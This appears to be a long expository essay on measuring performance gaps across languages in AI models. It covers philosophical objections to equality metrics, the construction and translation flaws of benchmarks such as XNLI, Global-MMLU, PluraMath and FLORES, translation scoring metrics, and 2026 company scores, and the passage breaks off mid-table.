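Suppose the developer of model A made its answers in English, Spanish and Swahili worse, until those scores matched its Yoruba score of 60. The range, the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient would all fall to zero, their best possible value, even though most users would be worse off and none would be better off. Switching from model A to model B would be worse still, because Yoruba speakers would also lose 5 points.

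The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this problem for equality in general in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). If it is in itself bad for some people to be worse off than others, then any event that removes an inequality is in one way an improvement, even a disaster that brings the better-off down to the level of everyone else. Many people find this absurd, and Parfit named their complaint the Levelling Down Objection.

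Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that common methods for making software fairer level down. They illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can reclassify uncertain Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary check-ups. Once there are too many false alarms, the developers can close the rest of the gap only by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, which makes the system miss more of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

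Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran examples from the guides to two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between men and women narrowed partly because results for the better-off group got worse. Readers can't see this if a report gives only the size of the gap. The researchers think the size of the gap is useful as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, but a bad basis for deciding which system to release.

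Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" for losses that bring no gain to anyone else. Developers of language models have little reason to make a model's English worse on purpose, but they can level down by accident if they train several versions of a model and release the one with the lowest Gini coefficient. Training a model on more languages may also lower its English score somewhat, but this is not levelling down if the loss is needed to improve its Yoruba score.

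One egalitarian reply, in Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, is that the objection depends on a hidden premise that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. Temkin rejects this premise. One of his counterexamples is a world where saints fare as well as they deserve and sinners fare even better. This world is worse for nobody than one where everyone gets what they deserve, but many would still call it less just. Undeserved inequality can be bad in the same way, because it is unfair. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world where only some are, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should be blinded, since equality is only one of the things that matter.

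Parfit (2012) held that a moral theory should judge levelling down to be worse on the whole and also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. The objection is that levelling down has nothing good about it. Temkin and Parfit therefore agree about what to do but disagree about whether the spoiled version of model A would be better in any way.

A different reply is that inequality is wrong because of how somebody brought it about. Parfit notes that someone with this view can hold that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others brought down. This view fits language models rather well, since a Yoruba speaker who pays the same price as an English speaker can fairly ask for better performance in Yoruba but would gain nothing from worse performance in English.

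Lowering the higher score sometimes helps speakers of the lower-scoring language. If an English speaker and a Yoruba speaker compete for a job and both use model A to prepare their applications, the English speaker gets better advice, which puts the Yoruba speaker at a disadvantage. The objection doesn't apply in such cases, because someone benefits from the change, but it applies fully when people aren't competing, as when they ask about their own health.

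### Combining benefit with equality

Most egalitarians care about benefit as well as equality. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a measure that combines the two for comparing national incomes. It equals a weighted average that gives more weight to lower scores. With four languages, the weights from worst to best are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so model A gets (7 × 60 + 5 × 80 + 3 × 88 + 1 × 90) / 16 = 73.4. Because every weight is positive, Sen's measure falls whenever one score falls and the others stay the same. Reducing model A's three higher scores to 60 would lower it from 73.4 to 60.

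One point in Yoruba therefore counts as much as seven points in English, as long as the order of the languages stays the same. The idea of fairness does not require this exact rate. Parfit observes that people who value both equality and total benefit have no principled way of weighing one against the other and must use their judgement. Those who use the formula accept its rate instead of making that judgement themselves.

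Sen's measure reverses the order of two models on reasoning tests in the results of Uppadhyay and colleagues. Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B had a higher mean than Sarvam-105B (0.677 against 0.648), but Sarvam had a lower Gini coefficient (0.075 against 0.120). Sarvam therefore scored slightly higher on Sen's measure, with 0.599 against 0.598. This difference is small enough to treat the two models as about equally good by this standard.

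Sen's measure weights each language by its rank. Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism, the Priority View, bases the weight on how badly off people are in absolute terms. He compares the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. On this view, the same gain for Yoruba matters more at a score of 30 than at 60, even if Yoruba is the worst-served language in both cases. A large enough gain for English speakers can still outweigh it, which Choudhury and Deshpande's rule does not allow.

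The worst-language score has a related weakness, because it stays at 60 when the developer makes model A worse in its other languages. Choudhury and Deshpande therefore add a tie-breaker. When the lowest scores are equal, it compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. The original model A beats the worsened version on the second-lowest score, by 80 to 60.

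Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard that every group must reach. If the minimum for some use is 70%, model A meets it in three languages and B in none. A buyer can see from this result where each model is good enough to use, and the developer can improve it only by raising scores. But the minimum must be based on the task. With a minimum of 50%, both models would pass in all four languages, and the result would not show the 30-point difference between English and Yoruba in model A.

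### Languages, speakers and dialects

The philosophical arguments about equality are about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes equality of distribution as a demand that individuals get an equal share of some goods. Most of the summaries above, however, treat each language as one individual.

Choudhury and Deshpande deliberately treat a language as an entity with its own grammar and vocabulary, so it makes sense to give every language the same tasks and compare the results. If a language instead stands for a group of people, the system should be judged by how useful it is to them, and a good predictive keyboard may help them more than a high score on a test of logical inference. Choudhury and Deshpande consider this second approach important in practice, but the usual tests do not measure usefulness.

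Weighting languages by their number of speakers takes people into account, but it counts multilingual people more than once. Khanuja and colleagues add first-, second- and third-language speakers for 22 official Indian languages and English. Their figures add up to 1,566 million, although the 2011 census counted about 1,210 million people in India. The method counts someone who speaks Santali, Hindi and English three times and someone who speaks only Santali once, so it gives the least weight to the people who depend most on a single language.

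Suppose that 20 million of the 50 million Yoruba speakers in the example also read English well. With model A, they can switch to English and get 90%, while the other 30 million have to accept 60%. A speaker-weighted average does not distinguish between the two groups. A summary of what people can get would use each person's best available language. It would also need to account for bilingual people who prefer Yoruba and should not have to switch.

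Counting only first-language speakers avoids the double counting and changes the weights considerably. Using rough figures of 400 million speakers for English, 500 million for Spanish, 10 million for Swahili and 45 million for Yoruba, Yoruba's weight doubles to 4.7%. Swahili's falls to about 1%, because most of its speakers learned it as an additional language. Model A's average falls only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.4, because English and Spanish still make up almost all of the total.

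A single score for a language can also hide differences among its speakers. When Blasi and colleagues compared question-answering results for spoken varieties, the utility for speakers of Coastal Swahili was about 10% lower in Tanzania than in Kenya. The spoken varieties of Arabic differed little, but all scored lower than Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

Splitting a language into dialects can lower the Gini coefficient even though it reveals an inequality that the single score hid. If model A's Swahili score of 80 is the average of 84 for a Kenyan variety and 76 for a Tanzanian one, listing them separately gives five scores in total. The Gini coefficient then falls from 0.077 to 0.072, because the test now has two varieties with middling scores and Yoruba makes up a smaller share of the whole. Giving each dialect half the weight of a full language would avoid this, as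 would calculating inequality between speakers instead.

### Adding and dropping languages

The list of languages affects every summary, even when the model stays the same. The table shows model A with its original four languages, without Yoruba, with German (89) and French (87) added, and with Warlpiri, an Australian language with a few thousand speakers, added at a score of zero. The speaker-weighted scores assume 130 million speakers of German and 300 million of French.

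| Summary of model A | Four languages | Without Yoruba | With German and French | With Warlpiri at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.5 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 63.6 |
| Speaker-weighted score | 88.3 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Range | 30 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.060 | 0.262 |
| Worst-language score | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
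| Sen's measure | 73.4 | 83.8 | 77.4 | 47.0 |

Dropping Yoruba improves all seven numbers, and adding two well-served European languages improves four, so a company could report progress towards equality without changing its model. Adding Warlpiri drastically changes every summary except the speaker-weighted one, which gives it almost no weight. Two models' summaries are comparable only if they cover the same languages, and a published summary should include the score for each language.

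The hardest decision is how to count languages that have no test. Leaving them out of an average amounts to assuming that models do as well in them as in the tested ones. Song and colleagues instead count them as zero, which is too low for any untested language that a model can handle. With 6,671 languages included, their Gini coefficient for named entity recognition is 0.992. It would have been 0.991 even if the systems had scored the same in all 60 covered languages, so the figure mainly reflects the lack of tests and submissions. Portuguese also appears among their most under-served languages, because the large multilingual test collections did not include it. Song and colleagues partly intend the method to reflect missing tests, since anyone who contributes a test for a new language then raises the global score.

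## XNLI, Global-MMLU and other translated question sets

Most of the scores that go into these summaries come from translated tests. A translator can make a question harder or easier, or change which answer is right. The best-studied example is XNLI, a 2018 test of sentence understanding in which later researchers found several faults.

### How XNLI works

Each item in XNLI has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The system must answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. In one English item, the premise is "You don't have to stay there" and the hypothesis is "You can leave", so the right answer is entailment. The three answers are equally common, so blind guessing scores 33%.

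To build *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) started with 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents and an adventure novel. Online workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one for each possible label, which made 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then labelled each pair, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 93% of the pairs. Professional translators put all the pairs into 14 other languages, including French, Spanish, Swahili and Urdu. Conneau and colleagues copied the English labels to the translations instead of having them labelled again.

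XNLI uses translated examples rather than newly written ones because people in different countries might interpret the writing instructions differently, and the scores would then reflect those differences as well. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately so that they would not add information from a premise to its hypothesis.

Copying the labels works only if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Conneau and colleagues found one Chinese pair where it did not. In English, "upright" followed from "standing", but the translator wrote "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". To find out how common such cases were, they asked two bilingual annotators to label 100 pairs in English and 100 different pairs in French. The annotators recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French pairs, and Conneau and colleagues concluded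 that translation had preserved the relation.

This check was too small to rule out a serious loss. With 100 pairs in each language, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 12 points. French is also one of the easiest languages to find good translators for, and there was no such check for Swahili or Urdu.

XNLI tests whether a system trained on English examples can judge in another language if one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. It doesn't measure cultural differences in what people write about and how they phrase it, which Conneau and colleagues list as a limitation. A system can also score well without fully understanding the sentences. Words like "no", "not" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction in all 15 languages, and on similar English data a system that saw only one sentence of each pair scored about 53%.

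The early scores are now of historical interest. In 2018 the best system scored 73.7% in English. In Urdu it scored 59.3% when a program first translated the test into English, and 58.4% when a multilingual version processed the Urdu directly. In 2020 XLM-R scored 88.8% in English and 71.7% in Urdu.

### Lost word overlap

Some of the gap in XNLI scores arises because the premise and hypothesis in each pair were translated separately. Models trained on English pairs learn a shortcut, which is that the answer is usually entailment if the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise. Separate translations may use different words for the same English word, which reduces the overlap and makes the shortcut fail. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found that XLM-R answered "entailment" for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0%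 of the pairs in other languages. The correct share was 33.3% in every language.

Training XLM-R on examples machine-translated from English into Finnish, which is not one of XNLI's languages, raised its average score in the 14 languages other than English from 80.4% to 82.9% and hardly changed its English score. The gap therefore fell from 10.0 to 7.3 points, although the model was trained on no extra text in any of the 14 languages and had only adapted to translated text.

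In a second experiment, Artetxe and colleagues reversed the direction of translation. They had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish and professionals translate them into English.

| XLM-R's score | English | Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs written in English (XNLI) | 90.5 | 85.5 | English ahead by 5.0 |
| Pairs written in Spanish | 77.5 | 81.0 | Spanish ahead by 3.5 |

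The model did better in whichever language people originally wrote in. If translation lowers scores by the same number of points in both directions, it lowers them by 4.25 points here, and only 0.75 points of XNLI's 5-point Spanish gap come from the language itself. This rough estimate uses one pair of languages and two different collections of text, but it suggests that XNLI greatly overstated the Spanish gap.

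The effect was weaker in question-answering tests where translators could see the passage and the question together. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommend translating whole documents, or writing the original items in a language other than English and translating them into English too. Modern chatbots don't learn the task from a single set of English examples, so they may depend less on this shortcut.

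### Wrong translations

XNLI also contains plain mistakes. For *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) had native speakers label 200 pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. The gaps between English and the other two languages are too large to be sampling noise.

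In one English pair, "a pretty scary day" contradicts "a relaxing day". The Urdu translator took "pretty" to mean beautiful and left out "scary", so the Urdu premise describes a beautiful day. XLM-R answered "neutral", which is reasonable for the Urdu sentences, but the label copied from the English pair was "contradiction", so the answer was counted as wrong.

To estimate how many points the model lost because of such errors, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the professional translations with new ones from Google Translate and reran the model. The model scored 89.3% on the English originals.

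| XLM-R's score | French | Hindi | Swahili | Urdu | Average of 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translation | 83.5 | 77.2 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| Google Translate | 85.3 | 82.1 | 77.3 | 81.8 | 83.6 |

The average gap to English fell from 9.4 to 5.7 points, and the Urdu gap fell from 15.3 to 7.5. Agrawal and colleagues also report a larger fall, from about 7 points to 2.7, but in that test a translation program translated the sentences into each language and back, so the model was reading English. *XNLI 2.0* (2023) also blames wrong translations in the original set and offers new ones made with more recent software.

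The scores on machine translations may be too high, however. Translation software tends to follow the English wording closely, which helps a model that learned the task in English. The software also makes mistakes, and native speakers recovered the original label for only 71% of the machine-translated Urdu pairs. XLM-R's real gap in Urdu was probably between 7.5 and 15.3 points.

XLM-R matched the copied Urdu labels more often than the native speakers did (74% against 60%). The speakers saw only a sample of the pairs, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. More likely, the model had learned cues such as negation words, which can indicate the original label even when the rest of the translation is wrong.

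Bad translations make a measured gap look larger, because the model loses points on questions where a fluent speaker's answer would also be marked wrong. Translations with English-like wording can make the gap look smaller, because the test lacks the kind of sentences that Urdu speakers write.

### MGSM

MGSM, the school arithmetic test, was translated more carefully. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) describes how professionals translated the first 250 problems from the test portion of an English collection into ten languages. The translators were all native speakers with at least two years' experience, and they signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The translation agency had another translator review a random sample and compared the wording with the output of popular translation programs.

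A numerical answer also avoids XNLI's problem with copied labels, since an answer of 18 dollars is the same in any language. But a mistake in the question can still make the expected answer wrong, and later researchers traced part of the apparent French gap on MGSM to translation errors and scoring details. MGSM also uses the digits 0 to 9 in every language, so it does not test whether a model can read the digits of scripts that have their own.

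In 2022, Google's PaLM solved 62.4% of the problems in English and 35.2% in Swahili when it reasoned in the language of the question. GPT-3 solved 53.6% in English, 11.2% in Swahili and 0.4% in Telugu, or one problem out of 250. By early 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 89.3%. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the test as too easy for recent models. This is true for the original languages, but models tested in 2026 still made many mistakes on the later Yoruba version.

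### Who translated Global-MMLU

Global-MMLU, which Anthropic used for its table of scores relative to English, contains about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024, *Global MMLU*) first ran the English questions through Google Translate. They then replaced or corrected the translations wherever they could find people to do it, so translation quality varies by language.

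| Who translated or checked the questions | Languages |
|---|---|
| Professionals (14 languages) | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Google Translate, with corrections from community contributors (11) | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
| Google Translate alone (16) | Chichewa, Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish |

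Ten of the professional translations come from MMMLU, a version of the test that OpenAI commissioned. In the second group, contributors edited an average of 362 questions per language, less than 3% of the test, and the rest is unedited machine translation. Eight of the 12 low-resource languages for which Anthropic reports individual scores have no human translation at all.

Singh and colleagues compared scores on human and machine translations of the same questions in three languages. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine version. Singh and colleagues think this is because models learn low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text, so the machine version is closer to their training data. If so, the scores in languages like Igbo and Hausa overstate how well a model understands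 what people write.

But the professional Yoruba translation may contain errors that Google Translate avoided, as happened with Urdu in XNLI, and these could also explain the result. Singh and colleagues' comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. To test them, Yoruba speakers could answer both versions, as Agrawal and colleagues' annotators did for Urdu. A question-by-question analysis (differential item functioning) could show which questions to check first.

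### Culturally sensitive questions

Even a perfectly translated question can test the wrong knowledge. MMLU includes exams in US history, US accounting and US law, and so does its Yoruba version. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. The researchers classed a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators said that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. This was true of 792 questions, or 28%.

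Among the questions that needed knowledge of one culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 1.1% about African cultures. Of those that needed knowledge of one region, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. The share of questions that needed such knowledge ranged from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science and mathematics. The 28% figure depends on how these questions are defined. For example, every question in the Moral Scenarios subject counts because its instruction mentions moral standards in the United States.

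The large open-weight models averaged 66.8% on culturally sensitive questions and 61.6% on the rest. Singh and colleagues attribute this difference to the subjects, since models do better in history and social science than in medicine and mathematics.

Culturally sensitive questions add little to the differences between languages, and the amount of text a language has matters far more. In low-resource languages, the standard deviation of scores averaged 6.8 points on culturally sensitive questions and 6.4 on the others. In high-resource languages, it averaged 3.9 and 3.2.

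The choice of questions affects how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions in each language, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. An average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, by 7.3 places in total, compared with 3.4 models and 3.7 places on the others. Medium-sized models moved most, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly moved.

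Some of this contrast comes from the different sizes of the two subsets. The culturally sensitive questions make up only 28% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to agree with the full ranking less closely than one based on the other 72%. Having fewer questions also makes their scores noisier. However, rankings still shifted more on culturally sensitive questions in Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, so the effect is probably real.

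For someone choosing a model for Nigerian users, the larger problem is that neither ranking measures knowledge of Nigeria. A model could answer every question correctly in Yoruba and still know almost nothing about Nigerian law or history.

### Company scores in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic reported scores for individual languages in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (A system card is the report that a company publishes about a new model.) The card also contains the newest scores for OpenAI and Google models that are directly comparable. Anthropic ran all the models on Global-MMLU itself, with these results in per cent:

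| | English | High-resource average | Mid-resource average | Low-resource average | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 85.5 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 83.8 | 76.7 | 80.3 |

In high-resource languages, all four models score on average within about two points of their English score. They differ mainly in the 12 low-resource languages, where Gemini loses 5.0 points and Sonnet 9.1. Anthropic found that its models lost the most in African languages and scored lowest in Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba.

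These scores also help to separate translation errors from weaknesses in the models. Gemini scored 88.1% on the machine-translated Igbo questions, only 6.3 points below its English score. Translation errors should lower Sonnet's score about as much as Gemini's, assuming Gemini is no better at guessing what a garbled question meant. They can therefore explain at most about 6 of the 16 points that Sonnet lost in Igbo, and the rest is probably due to Sonnet's weaker Igbo.

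Gemini and GPT-5.2 Pro both score lowest in Yoruba, one of only two low-resource languages in the test with a professional translation. Both score higher in Igbo and Chichewa, where the questions are unedited Google Translate output. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that models do better on machine-translated Yoruba, although the two models may just be better at Igbo and Chichewa.

The comparison between companies is less certain than the comparison between languages because the models did different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic ran its 4.6 models at maximum effort, Gemini at its default of high and GPT-5.2 Pro at its default of medium. On a sample of English questions, the median reasoning length was 1,078 tokens for Gemini, 246 for Sonnet and 127 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Longer reasoning can affect scores a lot. Sonnet scored about 7 points lower on Global-MMLU with its reasoning turned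 off.

The gap has since narrowed, at least for Anthropic's strongest models. Opus 4.6's Yoruba score was 87% of its English score, while Claude Fable 5.2's was 98.5%, according to the company's November 2026 table. Most of the Yoruba gap on the translated questions thus disappeared within a year. The questions have not changed, so the improvement may not extend to Nigerian topics or ordinary written Yoruba.

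Anthropic also uses MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten languages of India. Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi and 91.7% in English, and its average over the Indian languages was 2.3 points below English. Its weakest language was Malayalam, at 87.0%. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic added INCLUDE, a set of questions from local exams in 44 languages. In the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of the model's output varies by language.

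A single multilingual average hides most of the gaps between languages. On MMMLU, the Sonnet 4.6 card lists 91.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 91.1% for Opus 4.6 and 89.6% for GPT-5.2, without scores for individual languages. Only two of MMMLU's 14 languages, Swahili and Yoruba, are low-resource.

### Languages missing from the reports

Global-MMLU covers 42 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. It leaves out Urdu, Tamil, Marathi, Thai, Burmese and Zulu, as well as every Indigenous language of the Americas. MILU includes Tamil and Marathi, but neither test covers Urdu, the language in which native speakers found so many errors in XNLI. Neither test reports separate scores for dialects.

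Safety tests cover even fewer languages. Anthropic tested how Sonnet 4.6 responds to single harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. These don't include any of the low-resource languages where the model's performance on exam questions dropped most.

### PluraMath and harder mathematics

Harder mathematics tests avoid the ceiling that models have reached on MGSM, but they mostly cover languages with plenty of text. *PolyMath* has 500 problems, from school level to mathematical olympiads, in 18 mainly high-resource languages. The two best models tested scored 54.6 and 52.2 out of 100. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) added 18 languages, ranging from Hindi, with 600 million native speakers, to Lower Sorbian, with about 7,000. Nine of the added languages, including Uzbek, Kazakh, Odia and Tatar, are missing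 from Global-MMLU.

Translation programs produced the first drafts, and native speakers with training in mathematics or computer science checked every problem. These checkers revised fewer than 10 of the 500 problems in Hindi and Odia but all 500 in Uzbek and Kazakh. Without these checks, the quality of the test would have varied widely between languages. The checkers also found some wrong answers in the English originals.

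Hämmerl and colleagues then tested 27 models. The score gives more weight to harder problems, with the hardest of the four levels counting for just over half. On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in the 18 languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was smallest in Greek and Polish, at 0.67 points, and largest in Chuvash and Amharic, at 4.86. Scores tended to be higher in languages with more resources (a rank correlation of 0.65). The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less across languages than those of the smaller models.

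Most of the scores were below 20, so an average gap of 2.15 points is a sizable share of them. For example, a model that falls from 10 to 7.85 has lost more than a fifth of its score.

The scores are so low partly because Hämmerl and colleagues limited each reply to 2,000 tokens, and many models reached the limit before giving an answer. Correct answers also received no credit if the model failed to put them in the required box. These rules lower the scores in high-resource languages, which leaves less room for a gap. But a model that reasons in Amharic may need more tokens for the same steps and reach the limit sooner, which would widen the gap. Only a new run with a higher limit could show which effect is larger.

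## FLORES and the scoring of translations

FLORES is a test set of the same sentences in more than 200 languages, compared with 42 languages in Global-MMLU. A system translates each sentence, and a program compares the result with a professional translation, called the reference. FLORES was the first public translation test for many languages, and several other measures of the language gap now reuse its sentences.

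### How Meta built it

For *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) took 3,001 English sentences from 842 web articles. About a third of the sentences came from each of Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Professional agencies then translated every sentence into each of 101 languages.

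A program first checked each set of translations for text in the wrong language, unusual lengths and copying from online translation engines. Copying was the biggest problem, although the translators had been told not to do it. If a reference came from Google Translate, Google's system would score unfairly well against it. A second agency then rated the translations, noting the type of each error and whether it was minor, major or critical. Sets that scored below 90% went back to the translators. This happened to 45 languages, some of them three times. A few other candidate languages never reached 90% and were dropped. The reviewers read only a sample of the sentences, which *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) puts at a fifth.

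In 2022 Meta extended the set to FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in 204 combinations of language and script. Translators and reviewers now agreed on spelling, script and borrowed words before they started, and only 10 of the 73 languages that went through this process needed a second translation. The longest any language took was 287 days.

The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI), a volunteer community of researchers, maintains FLORES+, the current version of FLORES. The NLLB Team, which made FLORES-200, refers users to OLDI for newer versions. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes how language communities can add their own translations and correct existing ones. Scores from different years may therefore use different reference translations.

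### Counting shared words and characters

BLEU, the most common score, counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with the reference. If the reference is "She sold the eggs at the market today" and the system writes "She sold her eggs at the market today", seven of the system's eight words appear in the reference, and so do five of its seven pairs of neighbouring words.

chrF does the same with runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces.

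| Length of run | Word runs shared | Character runs shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 26 of 29 |
| 3 | 3 of 6 | 23 of 28 |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 21 of 27 |
| 5 | | 19 of 26 |
| 6 | | 17 of 25 |

BLEU multiplies the four fractions, which gives 0.125, and takes the fourth root, 0.595, usually written as 59.5 out of 100. It also penalizes translations shorter than the reference, because otherwise a system could score well by producing only the words most likely to be correct. With r words in the reference and c in the translation, the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c), which is 0.72 when the reference has eight words and the translation has six. On a real test, the program adds up the counts for all sentences before calculating the score.

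chrF averages the six character fractions in two ways: as a share of the translation's runs (precision, P) and as a share of the reference's runs (recall, R). It combines them as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. Here both sentences have 30 characters, so P and R are equal and the score is 81.2. A common variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words.

Neither score measures meaning. If the system had written "She sold no eggs at the market today", BLEU would still be 59.5 and chrF would be 80.1, although the sentence would mean the opposite.

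### Learned metrics

COMET, first published in 2020, is a neural network that predicts how a person would rate a translation. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated. It converts the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates a score from them. It can therefore give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference. Some versions need no reference.

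This method's weakness is that it needs human ratings. WMT (2026), the yearly conference on machine translation, says in a call for new data that such ratings exist for a limited number of languages and that nobody knows how well the metrics work in the others.

### Why two target languages do not share a scale

A word carries more meaning in some languages than in others. Abdulmumin and colleagues give the example "I know them", which is three words in Hausa (*Na san su*) and one in isiZulu (*Ngiyabazi*). If a system wrongly writes "you know them" in both, two of the three Hausa words still match (*Ka san su*), but the single isiZulu word (*Uyabazi*) does not. Comparing characters instead of words narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The chrF score would be 73 for the Hausa and 54 for the isiZulu.

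Similarly, the Hausa references often had plain *b* and *d* where standard Hausa has the hooked letters *ɓ* and *ɗ*, so a system that spelled these words correctly lost points.

In Burmese and Khmer, which don't put spaces between words, BLEU also depends on how the scoring program splits the text into words. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained one tokenizer on all the FLORES languages and counted matching sequences of its tokens instead of words. This score, spBLEU, makes results from different research groups comparable within a language. Its correlation with ordinary BLEU was 0.99 in French, Hindi and Chinese but only 0.41 in Tamil.

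It does not make languages comparable, as *XQ-MEval* (2026) found in an experiment on 102 FLORES sentences in nine languages. An AI model inserted serious errors into the reference translations, such as a missing phrase or a wrong meaning, and native speakers removed the failed attempts. The researchers could then compare translations with the same number of errors. The table gives the average scores with one error and with five.

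| | German | Japanese | Sinhala | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 84 → 48 | 81 → 36 | 86 → 53 | 85 → 48 |
| chrF++ | 91 → 66 | 75 → 44 | 91 → 67 | 87 → 57 |
| COMET | 87 → 64 | 93 → 77 | 93 → 80 | 88 → 71 |
| xCOMET | 91 → 55 | 81 → 32 | 70 → 20 | 64 → 21 |

A system that made one error per sentence in both German and Lao would appear far better in German when scored with xCOMET, a later version of COMET. COMET gave Sinhala translations with two errors an average score of 89, higher than German translations with one error. Four more errors lowered the COMET score by 13 points in Sinhala, compared with 23 in German.

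German and Japanese have the kind of detailed human ratings that developers use to train such metrics, while Sinhala and Lao have none. This probably explains only part of xCOMET's pattern, because Indonesian and Vietnamese also lack these ratings, yet their translations with one error scored 84 and 82, about the same as Japanese.

*XQ-MEval* proposes subtracting each language's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores before combining results across languages. For COMET, this slightly raised the rank correlation between the scores of individual translations and their true quality, from 0.42 to 0.48. Comparing two systems' scores in the same target language is much safer than comparing one system's scores for Lao and German.

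### Into English and out of English

Translating from Yoruba into English mainly tests whether a system understands Yoruba, while translating in the other direction tests whether it can write Yoruba. Averaging the two scores would hide the weakness of a system that reads a language well but writes it badly. A system needs both skills to answer a Yoruba speaker's question in Yoruba.

Goyal and colleagues found that a 2021 translation model averaged about 20 spBLEU when translating into English and 16 when translating out of it. For the 15 languages with the least training data, it averaged 5.0 when translating from them into all the others and 2.9 when translating into them. These gaps don't measure differences in skill alone, because the scores into English all use English references, while the scores out of English are averaged across a hundred languages with different scales. Dale and colleagues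 report the same pattern for newer models in Romansh, a language of Switzerland, which some models already translate from fairly well but still have difficulty translating into.

Scores for translation into English are therefore the better basis for comparing how well a system understands different languages. They are still imperfect, because the source sentence in Yoruba, for example, is itself a translation from English and may follow the English wording. Goyal and colleagues expected this to matter little for low-resource languages because systems still made many severe mistakes in them, but that argument gets weaker as systems improve.

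### What native speakers found in FLORES+

In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues had one native speaker per language check the first 50 sentences in Asante Twi (Ghana), Japanese, Jinghpaw (northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani (Iran).

| | Asante Twi | Japanese | Jinghpaw | South Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
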